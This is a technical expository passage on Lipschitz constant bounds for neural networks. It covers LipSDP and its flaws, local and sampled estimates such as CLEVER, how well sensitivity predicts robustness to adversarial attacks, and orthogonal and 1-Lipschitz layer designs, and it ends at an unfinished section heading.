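LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, bounds the whole network at once instead of treating each layer alone. It relies on a fact about activation functions such as ReLU, tanh and sigmoid: the slope between any two points on their graphs lies between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by $\Delta v$, its output therefore changes by some $\Delta z$ between 0 and $\Delta v$, so

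$$\Delta z\,(\Delta v - \Delta z) \ge 0.$$

For a network with one hidden layer, an input change $\Delta x$ changes the neurons' inputs by $\Delta v = W_0 \Delta x$ and the final output by $W_1 \Delta z$. LipSDP searches for a number $\rho$ and a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for each neuron such that

$$\rho\|\Delta x\|_2^2 - \|W_1 \Delta z\|_2^2 - 2\sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta z_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i) \ge 0$$

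for every $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, even combinations that the network could never produce. For the combinations it can produce, the slope constraint makes the sum at least zero. The output change $\|W_1 \Delta z\|_2$ is then at most $\sqrt{\rho}\,\|\Delta x\|_2$, so $\sqrt{\rho}$ is an upper bound on $L$. Finding the smallest $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Standard software can find its global minimum.

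In the diagonal example, the multipliers $\lambda_1 = 0.01$ and $\lambda_2 = 100$ work with $\rho = 1$. The left-hand side becomes

$$(\Delta x_1 - 0.1\,\Delta z_1)^2 + (\Delta x_2 - 10\,\Delta z_2)^2,$$

which is never negative, so LipSDP proves the exact constant of 1 where the product gave 100. This is the LipSDP-Neuron variant, which has one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer saves time by using a single multiplier for a whole layer, and its best bound here is about 50.

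The original paper also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds a constraint for every pair of neurons, and presented it as the most accurate variant, but its proof is wrong. The added constraint implies that if the inputs of two neurons change by the same amount, their outputs must too. But if two ReLU inputs both rise by 1 while the first neuron is on and the second stays off, only the first neuron's output changes. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) restates LipSDP with only the single-neuron multipliers, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) explains that this avoids the published counterexamples. The bounds from LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid.

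LipSDP's bound can still be loose, because it allows combinations of slopes that no input produces. The network $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$ outputs $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two neurons are never on together, but LipSDP includes the case where they are, which would give a slope of 2, so it cannot prove a bound below 2. The example also weakens part of the evidence that LipSDP is nearly exact. Fazlyab and colleagues compared its results with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they took to be a lower bound on $L$, but here that norm is 2, twice the true constant.

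Computation time is the other limitation. On a nine-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network of 500 layers and 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the results, which reintroduces the weakness of the product bound wherever two pieces join. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as still much less scalable than the simple product, despite later progress.

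### Smaller problems and smaller regions

Much of that progress comes from the structure of LipSDP's matrix, in which each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) used this structure to split the single large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones. The method is as accurate as LipSDP and faster, especially on deep networks.

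*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) goes through the network one layer at a time. At each step it solves a small problem involving only two neighbouring weight matrices, then passes on a matrix that summarises the layers so far. The amount of computation therefore grows only linearly with depth. The multipliers for early layers may not be the best for the whole network, because the method has to fix them before it reaches the later layers, but the result is still an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

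A certificate needs a bound only near one input, so the method also computes, layer by layer, the range of each neuron's input while the network's input stays within a given ball. It uses these ranges to narrow the limits on each neuron's slope. A ReLU neuron whose input stays positive throughout the ball has a slope of exactly 1, and one whose input stays negative has a slope of 0. For the network $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, a ball of radius 1 around $x = 5$ keeps the first neuron on and the second off. This rules out the impossible case where both neurons are on, and the bound falls from 2 to the exact value of 1.

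Xu and Sivaranjani tested three variants of their method on random networks with 30 to 70 layers and five inputs, using a ball of radius 1. The most accurate variant gave a bound more than $10^7$ times smaller than a split version of LipSDP-Neuron for one 40-layer network, and more than $10^9$ times smaller for one with 60 layers. It took roughly as long as the split version but used one processor core instead of three. The fastest variant replaces the optimisation with a formula and finishes almost instantly, but its bounds are looser. The ratios are so large partly because LipSDP bounds the slope everywhere, while the new method bounds it in a region where these networks happened to be nearly flat.

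Testing the method on progressively smaller balls gives a better idea of its accuracy. One 30-layer network had a product bound of $3.07 \times 10^{10}$ and a slope of 0.0015 at the centre of the ball. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3,125, the bounds from the two more accurate variants fell almost to that slope. No valid bound can be lower than the slope at the centre, so these bounds were nearly exact in the smallest balls.

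The gain was much smaller on a network trained to classify MNIST digits than on the random networks, where it was a factor of millions. The trained network had three hidden layers and a product bound of 236, and its training had penalised steep slopes. Using local bounds instead of the product made the average certified radius 6.14 times larger. The experiments covered only fully connected networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. Attention layers, the main component of language models, raise a further difficulty because they generally have no finite global Lipschitz constant.

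### Estimates from sampled gradients

For large image networks, researchers have often estimated the local Lipschitz constant from samples without proving a bound. The best-known method is CLEVER, which *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes and extends. CLEVER uses four steps to estimate how far an input is from being misclassified as a chosen class.

1. Draw many random points from a ball of radius $R$ around the input, in batches.

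2. At each point, compute the gradient of the gap between the predicted class's logit and the chosen class's logit, and keep the largest gradient norm in each batch.

3. Fit a reversed Weibull distribution to these maxima. Statisticians use this distribution for the largest values in samples from a quantity with an upper limit, and the fitted limit serves as the estimate of the local constant.

4. Divide the gap at the input by this estimate, and cap the result at $R$.

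The calculation needs only gradients, so it works on networks much too large for LipSDP. Weng and colleagues applied it to a 121-layer DenseNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With the second-most-likely class as the target, the average score was 0.142 in the $\ell_2$ norm. A strong attack needed an average perturbation of 0.206 on the same images, so the scores were plausible estimates of a safe radius.

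Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample places a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding each input number to one of 255 levels. The new network is about as easy to fool as the old one, but its output is constant on each step, so the gradient at random samples is almost surely zero and CLEVER gives the highest possible score. Because CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, Goodfellow then replaced the jumps with ramps. These make the constant finite but are so narrow that random samples are still unlikely to land on them.

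The one-input network from the previous section shows how this happens. It is flat except for a steep climb between 0.5 and 0.51, and the decision boundary is 0.395 away from the input at 0.9. If we draw 100 random points within a distance of 1 from that input, there is a 61% chance that they all miss the climb. Every sampled slope would then be zero, and the estimated safe radius would be 1, more than twice the distance to the boundary. More samples would find this climb but could still miss a narrower one.

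Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their own network works. A designer who knows about the staircase can treat its output as equal to its input when computing gradients. They tested this on DenseNet with two transformations that hide gradients, reducing the image to 3 bits per colour and compressing it as a JPEG. The average scores were 0.102 and 0.115, below the original 0.142, so hidden gradients did not inflate them. Weng and colleagues add that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids gradients that vanish when softmax saturates, and that sampling many points helps it escape small regions where gradients are uninformative.

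The reply addresses a staircase that the designer knows about, but not Goodfellow's broader concern. Rounding errors or saturated neurons can also hide gradients, and CLEVER gives no warning when they do. Even without such problems, a search can miss the steepest slope. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network with only two inputs, simulated annealing found a largest slope of 5.8, while the grid search found 17.1. A radius based on 5.8 would be about three times as large as the radius that 17.1 allows.

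## Whether measured sensitivity predicts successful attacks

A robustness certificate requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but an estimate that isn't an upper bound can still be useful for prediction if networks with lower estimates reliably withstand more attacks. Dirksen and colleagues state the usual expectation that networks with smaller constants are more robust. How well this holds depends on which constant researchers measure and which networks they compare.

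### Choosing an estimate

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared two easily computed estimates of the Lipschitz constant for networks trained without any control of it. The lower estimate is the largest Jacobian norm at any training input, and the upper estimate is the product of the layer bounds. For a toy problem with two inputs and three classes, the lower estimate was 135.8 and the upper one 389.1. A search over a million points found a steepest slope of 144.2, only about 6% above the lower estimate. The slope was greatest near the decision boundary, and some training points lay close to that boundary.

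For ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the two estimates differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. To look for steeper slopes between images, Khromov and Singh also took the 1,000 images where a smaller network, ResNet18, had its largest Jacobian norms, and measured the norms at a million weighted averages of these images. The norms rose by a factor of less than two, so the lower estimate seems much closer to the slopes near real data.

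The results don't include attack success rates, so they can't show whether either estimate predicts robustness. But an upper estimate that is wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude is unlikely to rank networks well, since its error could vary between networks by much more than the true Lipschitz constant does.

Even an exact global Lipschitz constant could be a misleading measure of robustness, because a network's output may change sharply only far from the data, as *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes. *The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) concludes that the local constant is a better indicator of robustness than the global one.

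### Local slopes in ten networks

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, first checked whether a network must be steep to classify the data correctly. If two images from different classes were almost identical, any network that classified both correctly would have to change its output sharply between them. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031 (8/255). In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the smallest distance is 0.094 after three duplicate or very noisy examples are removed, which is three times the budget. Attacks within these budgets therefore succeed because of what the networks have learned, rather than because the classes overlap.

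They then measured local sensitivity as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta} \frac{\|f(x_i + \delta) - f(x_i)\|_1}{\|\delta\|_\infty},$$

where $x_i$ is one of $n$ test images and $\delta$ can be any perturbation within the budget. For each image, a ten-step gradient search looks for the point where the output changes most relative to the distance moved, and the results are averaged over the images. The search can miss the steepest change, so this is an estimate and not a bound.

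Yang and colleagues attacked the networks with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and moves the image back inside the budget whenever it leaves. Their CIFAR-10 networks included one with ordinary training and others trained with several defences. Gradient regularization penalises steep loss gradients, and locally linear regularization penalises curvature in the loss. TRADES penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, with weight $\beta$. Robust self-training (RST) combines clean and robust accuracy, weighting robust accuracy by $\lambda$.

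| Training method | Local constant | Accuracy under PGD | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 13.05 | 48.58% | 84.46% |
| RST, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 20.67 | 39.58% | 85.11% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 3$ | 22.42 | 46.63% | 85.55% |
| RST, $\lambda = 1$ | 23.15 | 40.89% | 84.61% |
| RST, $\lambda = 2$ | 23.80 | 41.75% | 83.87% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 43.51% | 83.51% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 28.01 | 43.66% | 84.96% |
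| Gradient regularization | 28.53 | 21.32% | 80.74% |
| Locally linear regularization | 94.68 | 22.05% | 91.44% |
| Ordinary training | 425.71 | 0.00% | 93.81% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that local sensitivity is mostly correlated with accuracy under attack. In 33 of the 45 pairs among the ten networks, the network with the lower constant was more robust. But most of these 33 pairs include a network from the last three rows. Among the seven networks trained with TRADES, RST or adversarial training, the network with the lower constant was more robust in only 10 of 21 pairs, no better than chance. Gradient regularization and TRADES with $\beta = 1$ gave almost the same constant, yet TRADES had twice the accuracy under attack.

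The same two methods gave a clearer exception on Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The TRADES network had a constant of 2,145 and 79.9% accuracy under attack, while the gradient-regularized network had a constant of 887 and 62.1% accuracy.

A Lipschitz constant can also be low because a network has become less accurate. On MNIST, the smaller of two network designs had a constant of 2.87 with TRADES at $\beta = 6$ and 8.84 with adversarial training, but the TRADES network was less accurate under attack (93.7% against 97.2%). About half of that difference was also present on clean images. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) argues that the local constant is tied more directly to whether a prediction changes than to robust accuracy, which also requires the prediction to be correct. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz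 Training* (2026) points out the extreme case, a constant function, which has a Lipschitz constant of zero and is useless. For example, no attack can change the predictions of a network that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat, but its robust accuracy is 10%.

### Reducing the slope directly

Comparing existing networks can't show whether a lower constant makes a network harder to attack. It is more informative to lower the constant deliberately and then attack the result. Finlay and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer network called ResNeXt, using the largest Jacobian norm at any test image as their estimate. Their best-known result is a fall in this estimate from 13.70 to 1.32, but it took three changes to achieve:

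- a penalty on the largest loss gradient in each training batch
- adversarial training with small $\ell_2$ perturbations
- an extra layer that uses the tanh function to squash the logits into a limited range

Separate results for these changes show what each contributed. The attack in the table is PGD in the $\ell_2$ norm, and the median distance is the perturbation size at which the network misclassifies half of the test images.

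| Defence | Estimated constant | Error at distance 0.1 | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.70 | 54.0% | 0.09 |
| Penalty | 3.22 | 19.1% | 0.21 |
| Tanh layer | 5.87 | 24.0% | 0.34 |
| Penalty and tanh layer | 0.96 | 19.6% | 0.33 |
| Adversarial training | 5.22 | 13.5% | 0.30 |
| Adversarial training and tanh layer | 2.40 | 12.7% | 0.61 |
| All three | 1.32 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The results with the penalty alone are the best evidence that reducing steep slopes helps, because no adversarial examples were involved. The penalty more than doubled the median distance and raised the error on clean images only from 4.07% to 4.28%. But the improvement was limited to small perturbations. At the customary $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the network still misclassified 99.96% of the attacked images, compared with 63.8% with all three defences.

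The table also shows that the constant ranks networks poorly when they already have some defence. The network with the lowest constant, 0.96, has a median distance of 0.33. Adversarial training with the tanh layer gives a constant 2.5 times as large and a median distance almost twice as large. The network with all three defences has a constant of 1.32, as does a network trained with a different form of adversarial training and penalty, but the latter's median distance is only 0.34.

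Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) later found an even clearer exception with the same architecture. In *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, they penalised both the average and the largest loss gradient. When they made the penalty on the average ten times stronger, the estimated constant of the network's output rose from 2.14 to 8.93. The median distance also rose, from 0.31 to 0.48, so the network with the smaller constant was easier to attack.

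### Output scale, margin and adversarial training

Two networks' Lipschitz constants may differ only because their logits differ in scale, and rescaling logits does not change predictions. Anil and colleagues trained MNIST networks with an enforced constant of 1,000, so the networks would seem highly sensitive if ranked by constant alone. But they also trained for margins of 100 or 300, large enough to guarantee robustness at many inputs. With the constant fixed at 1,000, networks using another activation function had larger margins than ReLU networks and were more robust to attack.

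The ResNeXt results suggest the same problem. The undefended network's estimated constant was 1.89 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, about a seventh of the 13.70 on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Yet its median distance on CIFAR-100 was 0.047, about half the CIFAR-10 distance. Smaller margins could explain this, but Finlay and colleagues do not report margins, so this is untested.

Training length also affects the comparison. Khromov and Singh trained a small network on MNIST1D, a set of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits, and their lower estimate of its Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold during training. One possible reason is that the usual loss keeps rewarding larger logits. But the constant also grew under a squared-error loss, which doesn't reward ever larger outputs, so output scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

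The guarantee depends on the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, so this ratio would give a fairer comparison, ideally calculated for each image with a local constant. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Finlay and colleagues report it.

Adversarial training is a harder confounder to remove. It can both flatten the output and increase the margins that remain after an attack. If researchers mix adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, the Lipschitz constant may correlate strongly with robust accuracy simply because both differ between the two training methods. A useful test therefore needs many networks, including many trained by the same method.

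### A comparison of 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the largest such test in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight choices that included the architecture, training method, batch size and use of extra data. They attacked every network with ten-step PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of network pairs that two quantities put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if the quantities always agree, −1 if they always disagree and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of −0.40 between the constant and robust accuracy means that the network with the lower constant is more robust in 70% of pairs.

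| Measure | $\tau$ with test robust accuracy | Pairs ranked as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin on clean images | −0.14 | 43% |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.15 | 57.5% |
| Loss gradient at clean images | −0.17 | 58.5% |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.40 | 70% |
| Change in output probabilities under attack | −0.45 | 72.5% |
| Probability margin on attacked images | 0.60 | 80% |

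The product of spectral norms orders pairs barely better than chance, as its large errors would suggest. The local constant does considerably better but still puts three pairs in ten in the wrong order. The margin on clean images does slightly worse than chance, so the margin alone is no more informative than a measure of sensitivity alone.

The margin on attacked images is the best predictor in the table, but calculating it requires attacking the network with PGD. A positive margin means that the attack failed, so using the measure largely means predicting the results of an attack on test images from the results of the same attack on training images. This is a sensible way to predict robustness, but it makes the result less impressive.

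One other measure scored slightly higher, at 0.61. It is how much a network's weights can change before its accuracy on attacked images drops sharply. But that score came mostly from separating robust networks from non-robust ones. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with the same training method, the average $\tau$ fell to 0.29, and $\tau$ varied greatly between methods.

The local constant's average $\tau$ within a training method was −0.45, slightly stronger than in the full set, so its relationship with robustness isn't just a product of mixing ordinary and adversarially trained networks. This test is imperfect because networks trained by the same method can still differ a great deal. For example, adversarial training with a single attack step sometimes produces networks with almost no robustness to stronger attacks.

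The relationship was also unreliable in smaller comparisons. When Kim and colleagues varied only the architecture, the average $\tau$ for the local constant was −0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.49, so in some groups $\tau$ was close to zero or positive. They warn against judging one model better than another because it scores better on some measure. For the local constant, this warning applies most strongly to comparisons between two networks that already have good defences, where it did no better than chance in Yang and colleagues' results.

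Smaller comparisons give similar results. *RobustBench* (2020) compared CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and found that the ordinary one was less smooth at every layer than all the robustly trained ones. In 2025, Xu and Sivaranjani compared one ordinary and one robustly trained network and found that their certified local bounds were consistent with the failure rates under PGD at matching radii. These bounds are proved, whereas the earlier work relied on a search that might miss steep places.

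*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two fully connected networks with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy of about 45%. One has an upper bound of 15.2 on its Lipschitz constant and the other a bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the first network's accuracy fell more gradually as the $\ell_2$ perturbations grew. Equal clean accuracy removes one confounder, but the networks were also trained with different optimisers and may have had different margins. The direction of the relationship matches the earlier results, but comparing pairs of networks can't establish how strong it is.

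### Why average sensitivity misleads

An attacker needs only one direction that works, so averaging over directions can make a vulnerable network look stable. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial and random perturbations in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of classes and used a gradient-based attack to find a small adversarial perturbation for each image. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations of each image, drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the adversarial perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm.

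The table gives median results on test images. The last three columns show how many of the vulnerable images were misclassified after at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations.

| Data | Vulnerable to attack | Noise up to 2 times as large | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
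| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |

The contrast was even greater for existing ImageNet networks with 1,000 classes. The attack succeeded on 94.2% of images for ResNet50, but noise up to ten times as large as the attack's perturbation changed the prediction for only 2.5% of those images.

Random noise is less effective than an adversarial perturbation of the same length because little of it moves the image towards the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance $\varepsilon$. A random perturbation of length $\delta$ is spread over all $n$ dimensions, so it typically moves the image only about $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ in any one direction, including straight towards the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55, so noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation typically moves the image by only 18% of the distance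 to the boundary, and half of the time it moves the image away. For the ImageNet networks, with 150,528 inputs, the figure is less than 3%.

Sutton and colleagues prove that the probability of crossing a flat boundary with one random draw from the ball of radius $\delta$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball five times as large as the adversarial perturbation, this is about $3 \times 10^{-28}$. At ten times the size, it is about one in ten million. The experiments found many more failures than this, so the flat model can't be exactly right. The boundaries may be curved, or the attack may have missed closer points on them. If the true distance were half what the attack found, 2,000 draws at ten times the size would almost certainly include a failure.

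Random noise is therefore a poor test of security, and training with it was also a weak defence. When Sutton and colleagues added large random perturbations during training on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped considerably but vulnerability to attack did not fall significantly.

Averaging sensitivity over images causes a different problem. Suppose every image has a gap of 1 between the top two logits, and the gap shrinks at a constant rate as the attacker moves the image. In network A the rate is 0.1 for 90% of images and 10 for the rest, while in network B it is 1.09 for every image. Both have an average rate of 1.09. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can cause 10% of the images to be misclassified in A and none in B. With a budget of 0.95, the figure is still 10% in A, but every image in B can be misclassified. The average alone isn't enough to tell which network is safer, because that depends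 on how sensitivity varies between images and on the budget.

Averages can be misleading for real networks too. In the experiments of Finlay, Calder and colleagues, the undefended network had an average Jacobian norm of 0.37 on the test images. The network with the stronger penalty had an average of 0.47, but its median distance was more than five times that of the undefended network.

### Why a small gradient misleads

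Sensitivity at a single image is no safer a guide. Finlay, Calder and colleagues propose comparing the vulnerability of images by the size of the loss gradient. If $\ell(x)$ is the loss at an image and $\ell_0$ is the smallest loss at which the network misclassifies it, they estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example as

$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x)}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|}.$$

Like the margin guarantee, this measure divides a gap by a slope, but it uses only the slope at the starting point. It is justified for attacks that take a single step along the gradient. If the gradient is zero, such an attack fails because it doesn't change the image, but a different attack might still succeed.

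A classifier with one input shows how large the error can be. It outputs $\text{sigmoid}(kx) = 1/(1 + e^{-kx})$, the probability of cat, and predicts cat when this is above 0.5. The boundary is at $x = 0$ for every positive $k$, so an input at $x = 1$ is always 1 away from it.

| Quantity | $k = 1$ | $k = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at $x = 1$ | 0.197 | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Distance estimated from that slope | 1.18 | 12 million |
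| Largest slope anywhere | 0.25 | 5 |
| Distance certified by the largest slope | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| True distance | 1 | 1 |

The classifiers with $k = 1$ and $k = 20$ make the same prediction at every input, but their measured sensitivities differ. At $x = 1$, the slope of the sigmoid output is millions of times smaller for $k = 20$, which makes that classifier look safer, yet its Lipschitz constant is 20 times larger, which makes it look more sensitive. Using the score $kx$ before the sigmoid is applied avoids this problem. At $x = 1$ the score and its slope are both $k$, so dividing the score by the slope gives the correct distance to the decision boundary, 1, for both classifiers.

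The flat region can also make an attack fail. In the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, $\text{sigmoid}(20)$ rounds to exactly 1, and the usual formula for the slope then gives zero. PGD therefore leaves the input unchanged, although moving it by slightly more than 1 would change the prediction. CLEVER, the estimate from sampled gradients, can fail for the same reason.

Hidden gradients can make measured sensitivity and measured robustness correlate even when both measurements are wrong. A gradient search finds a low Lipschitz constant, a gradient attack finds few adversarial examples, and the two results seem to confirm each other.

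Finlay and colleagues also ran the Boundary attack, which needs only the network's predicted classes and no gradients. It offers a partial check on whether their tanh layer had merely hidden the gradients, because in that case the attack should have found smaller perturbations than PGD did. PGD remained the stronger attack in the $\ell_2$ norm on every network, although they ran the Boundary attack on only 1,000 images because it takes a lot of computation.

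The large comparison by Kim and colleagues lacks such a check. They used PGD instead of the stronger AutoAttack, partly because running AutoAttack on so many networks would have taken too much computation, and partly for consistency with measures that rely on PGD, including the local Lipschitz constant. Some of the 70% agreement between the local constant and robust accuracy may therefore come from using PGD to measure both.

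## Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

A designer can fix a network's Lipschitz constant before training starts, instead of bounding it once the network is finished. The usual choice is 1. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the product of the layer bounds stays at 1 however deep the network is, so the whole network can't increase the distance either. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the certified radius at an input is then the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which can be calculated from a single run of the network.

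### Layers that cannot stretch distances

Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018, divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value. This gives the layer an $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of 1 if the singular value is accurate. Designers usually compute it with the power method, and Brau and colleagues warn that this method approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early, the layer's constant stays slightly above 1 and the certified radii are too large.

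Normalization controls only the direction that a matrix stretches most. In the earlier pair of diagonal matrices, the first multiplies one number by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second does the reverse. Normalization changes these factors to 1 and 0.01, so the two layers together multiply both numbers by 0.01. The product bound is 1 but the true constant is 0.01, so certificates based on the bound are 100 times too small. Small singular values also shrink the gradients that training relies on, which is why *LipSSD* (2026), an object detector, keeps all its singular values close to 1.

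A square matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal. It rotates or reflects its input and preserves every distance, so the product bound for a chain of orthogonal matrices is exact. In Parseval networks, an early attempt (2017), training penalised departures from orthogonality, which made the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Later methods construct the orthogonal matrix directly.

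Björck iteration starts from a matrix $A_0$, scaled so that no singular value exceeds 1, and repeats the step

$$A_{k+1} = A_k\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}(I - A_k^\top A_k)\right).$$

Each step replaces every singular value $s$ with $s(3 - s^2)/2$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. The values never exceed 1, so stopping early leaves some of the allowed slope unused, but the bound still holds. Anil and colleagues used two or three steps each time the network processed data during training, and 15 or more at the end.

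The Cayley transform needs no repetition. It takes any square matrix $\theta$, forms $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, and uses the weights

$$W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

For every vector $x$, the vector $Ax$ is perpendicular to $x$, so by Pythagoras $x + Ax$ and $x - Ax$ have the same length. $W$ maps the first of these to the second, and every vector can be written in the form $x + Ax$, so $W$ preserves all lengths. For example, if $A$ has off-diagonal entries 0.5 and −0.5, then

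$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

a rotation by about 53 degrees. Training can change $\theta$ freely, and $W$ remains orthogonal.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because their full matrices are so large. A Fourier transform splits a circular convolution, whose filter wraps around the edges of the image, into a separate small matrix for each frequency. Trockman and Kolter applied the Cayley transform to each of these matrices in 2021. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the matrix $I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, which reverses every direction spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. $V$ can be narrow, which saves time and memory. The resulting network is called BRONet.

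Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid Fourier transforms in *LipNeXt*. They prove that a circular convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it merely shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Each training step moves these matrices within the set of orthogonal matrices instead of rebuilding them from free parameters. This requires little enough computation to train networks with two billion parameters. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

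### Residual layers and distance neurons

Many deep networks use residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output. If $g$ is 1-Lipschitz, $x + g(x)$ can still stretch distances by a factor of 2, and ten such layers by a factor of 1,024. Meunier and colleagues avoid this with the layer

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\, W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

This layer takes one discrete step along the gradient flow of a convex, or bowl-shaped, function. Two points that follow such a flow downhill never move further apart, but a discrete step can separate them if it is too long. The curvature of the function here lies between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$ in every direction, so a step of $2/\|W\|_2^2$ multiplies a small displacement by a factor between −1 and 1 along each principal direction and therefore cannot lengthen it.

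All these layers control $\ell_2$ distances. For $\ell_\infty$ distances, a designer can replace the usual weighted sum and activation with an $\ell_\infty$-distance neuron. This neuron stores a vector $w$ and a number $b$, and outputs

$$\|x - w\|_\infty + b.$$

By the triangle inequality, moving $x$ changes its distance from $w$ by at most the distance moved. Every neuron is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and so is every network built from them, with no constraint on $w$. If $x = (0.6, 0.4)$, $w = (0.2, 0.5)$ and $b = 0$, the output is 0.4, and changing each input by up to 0.03 keeps it between 0.37 and 0.43. The certified $\ell_\infty$ radius is half the margin. The output usually depends on only one input number, the one furthest from its stored value, so the gradient is zero for all the others and provides little information for training.

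### Training for a large margin

A Lipschitz constant of 1 makes the certificates valid but does not make the certified radii large. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, which disappears within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

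To certify a radius $\varepsilon$, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin $m$ above $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. The hinge loss turns this requirement into a training target:

$$\max(0, \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon - m),$$

where $m$ is now the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The loss is zero once the image is both correctly classified and certified. A common alternative keeps the usual cross-entropy loss but first subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's logit, so the network has to win with a handicap.

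Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network cannot enlarge every margin at once. In one of their experiments, no training image reached a margin above 2.0, even when they rewarded large margins more strongly. They therefore multiply the loss by $(1 - p)^5$, where $p$ is the handicapped probability of the correct class. The factor is about 0.03 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.00001 at $p = 0.9$, so images with large margins have almost no effect on training. In a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.5% to 76.9%.

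### What ReLU networks cannot express

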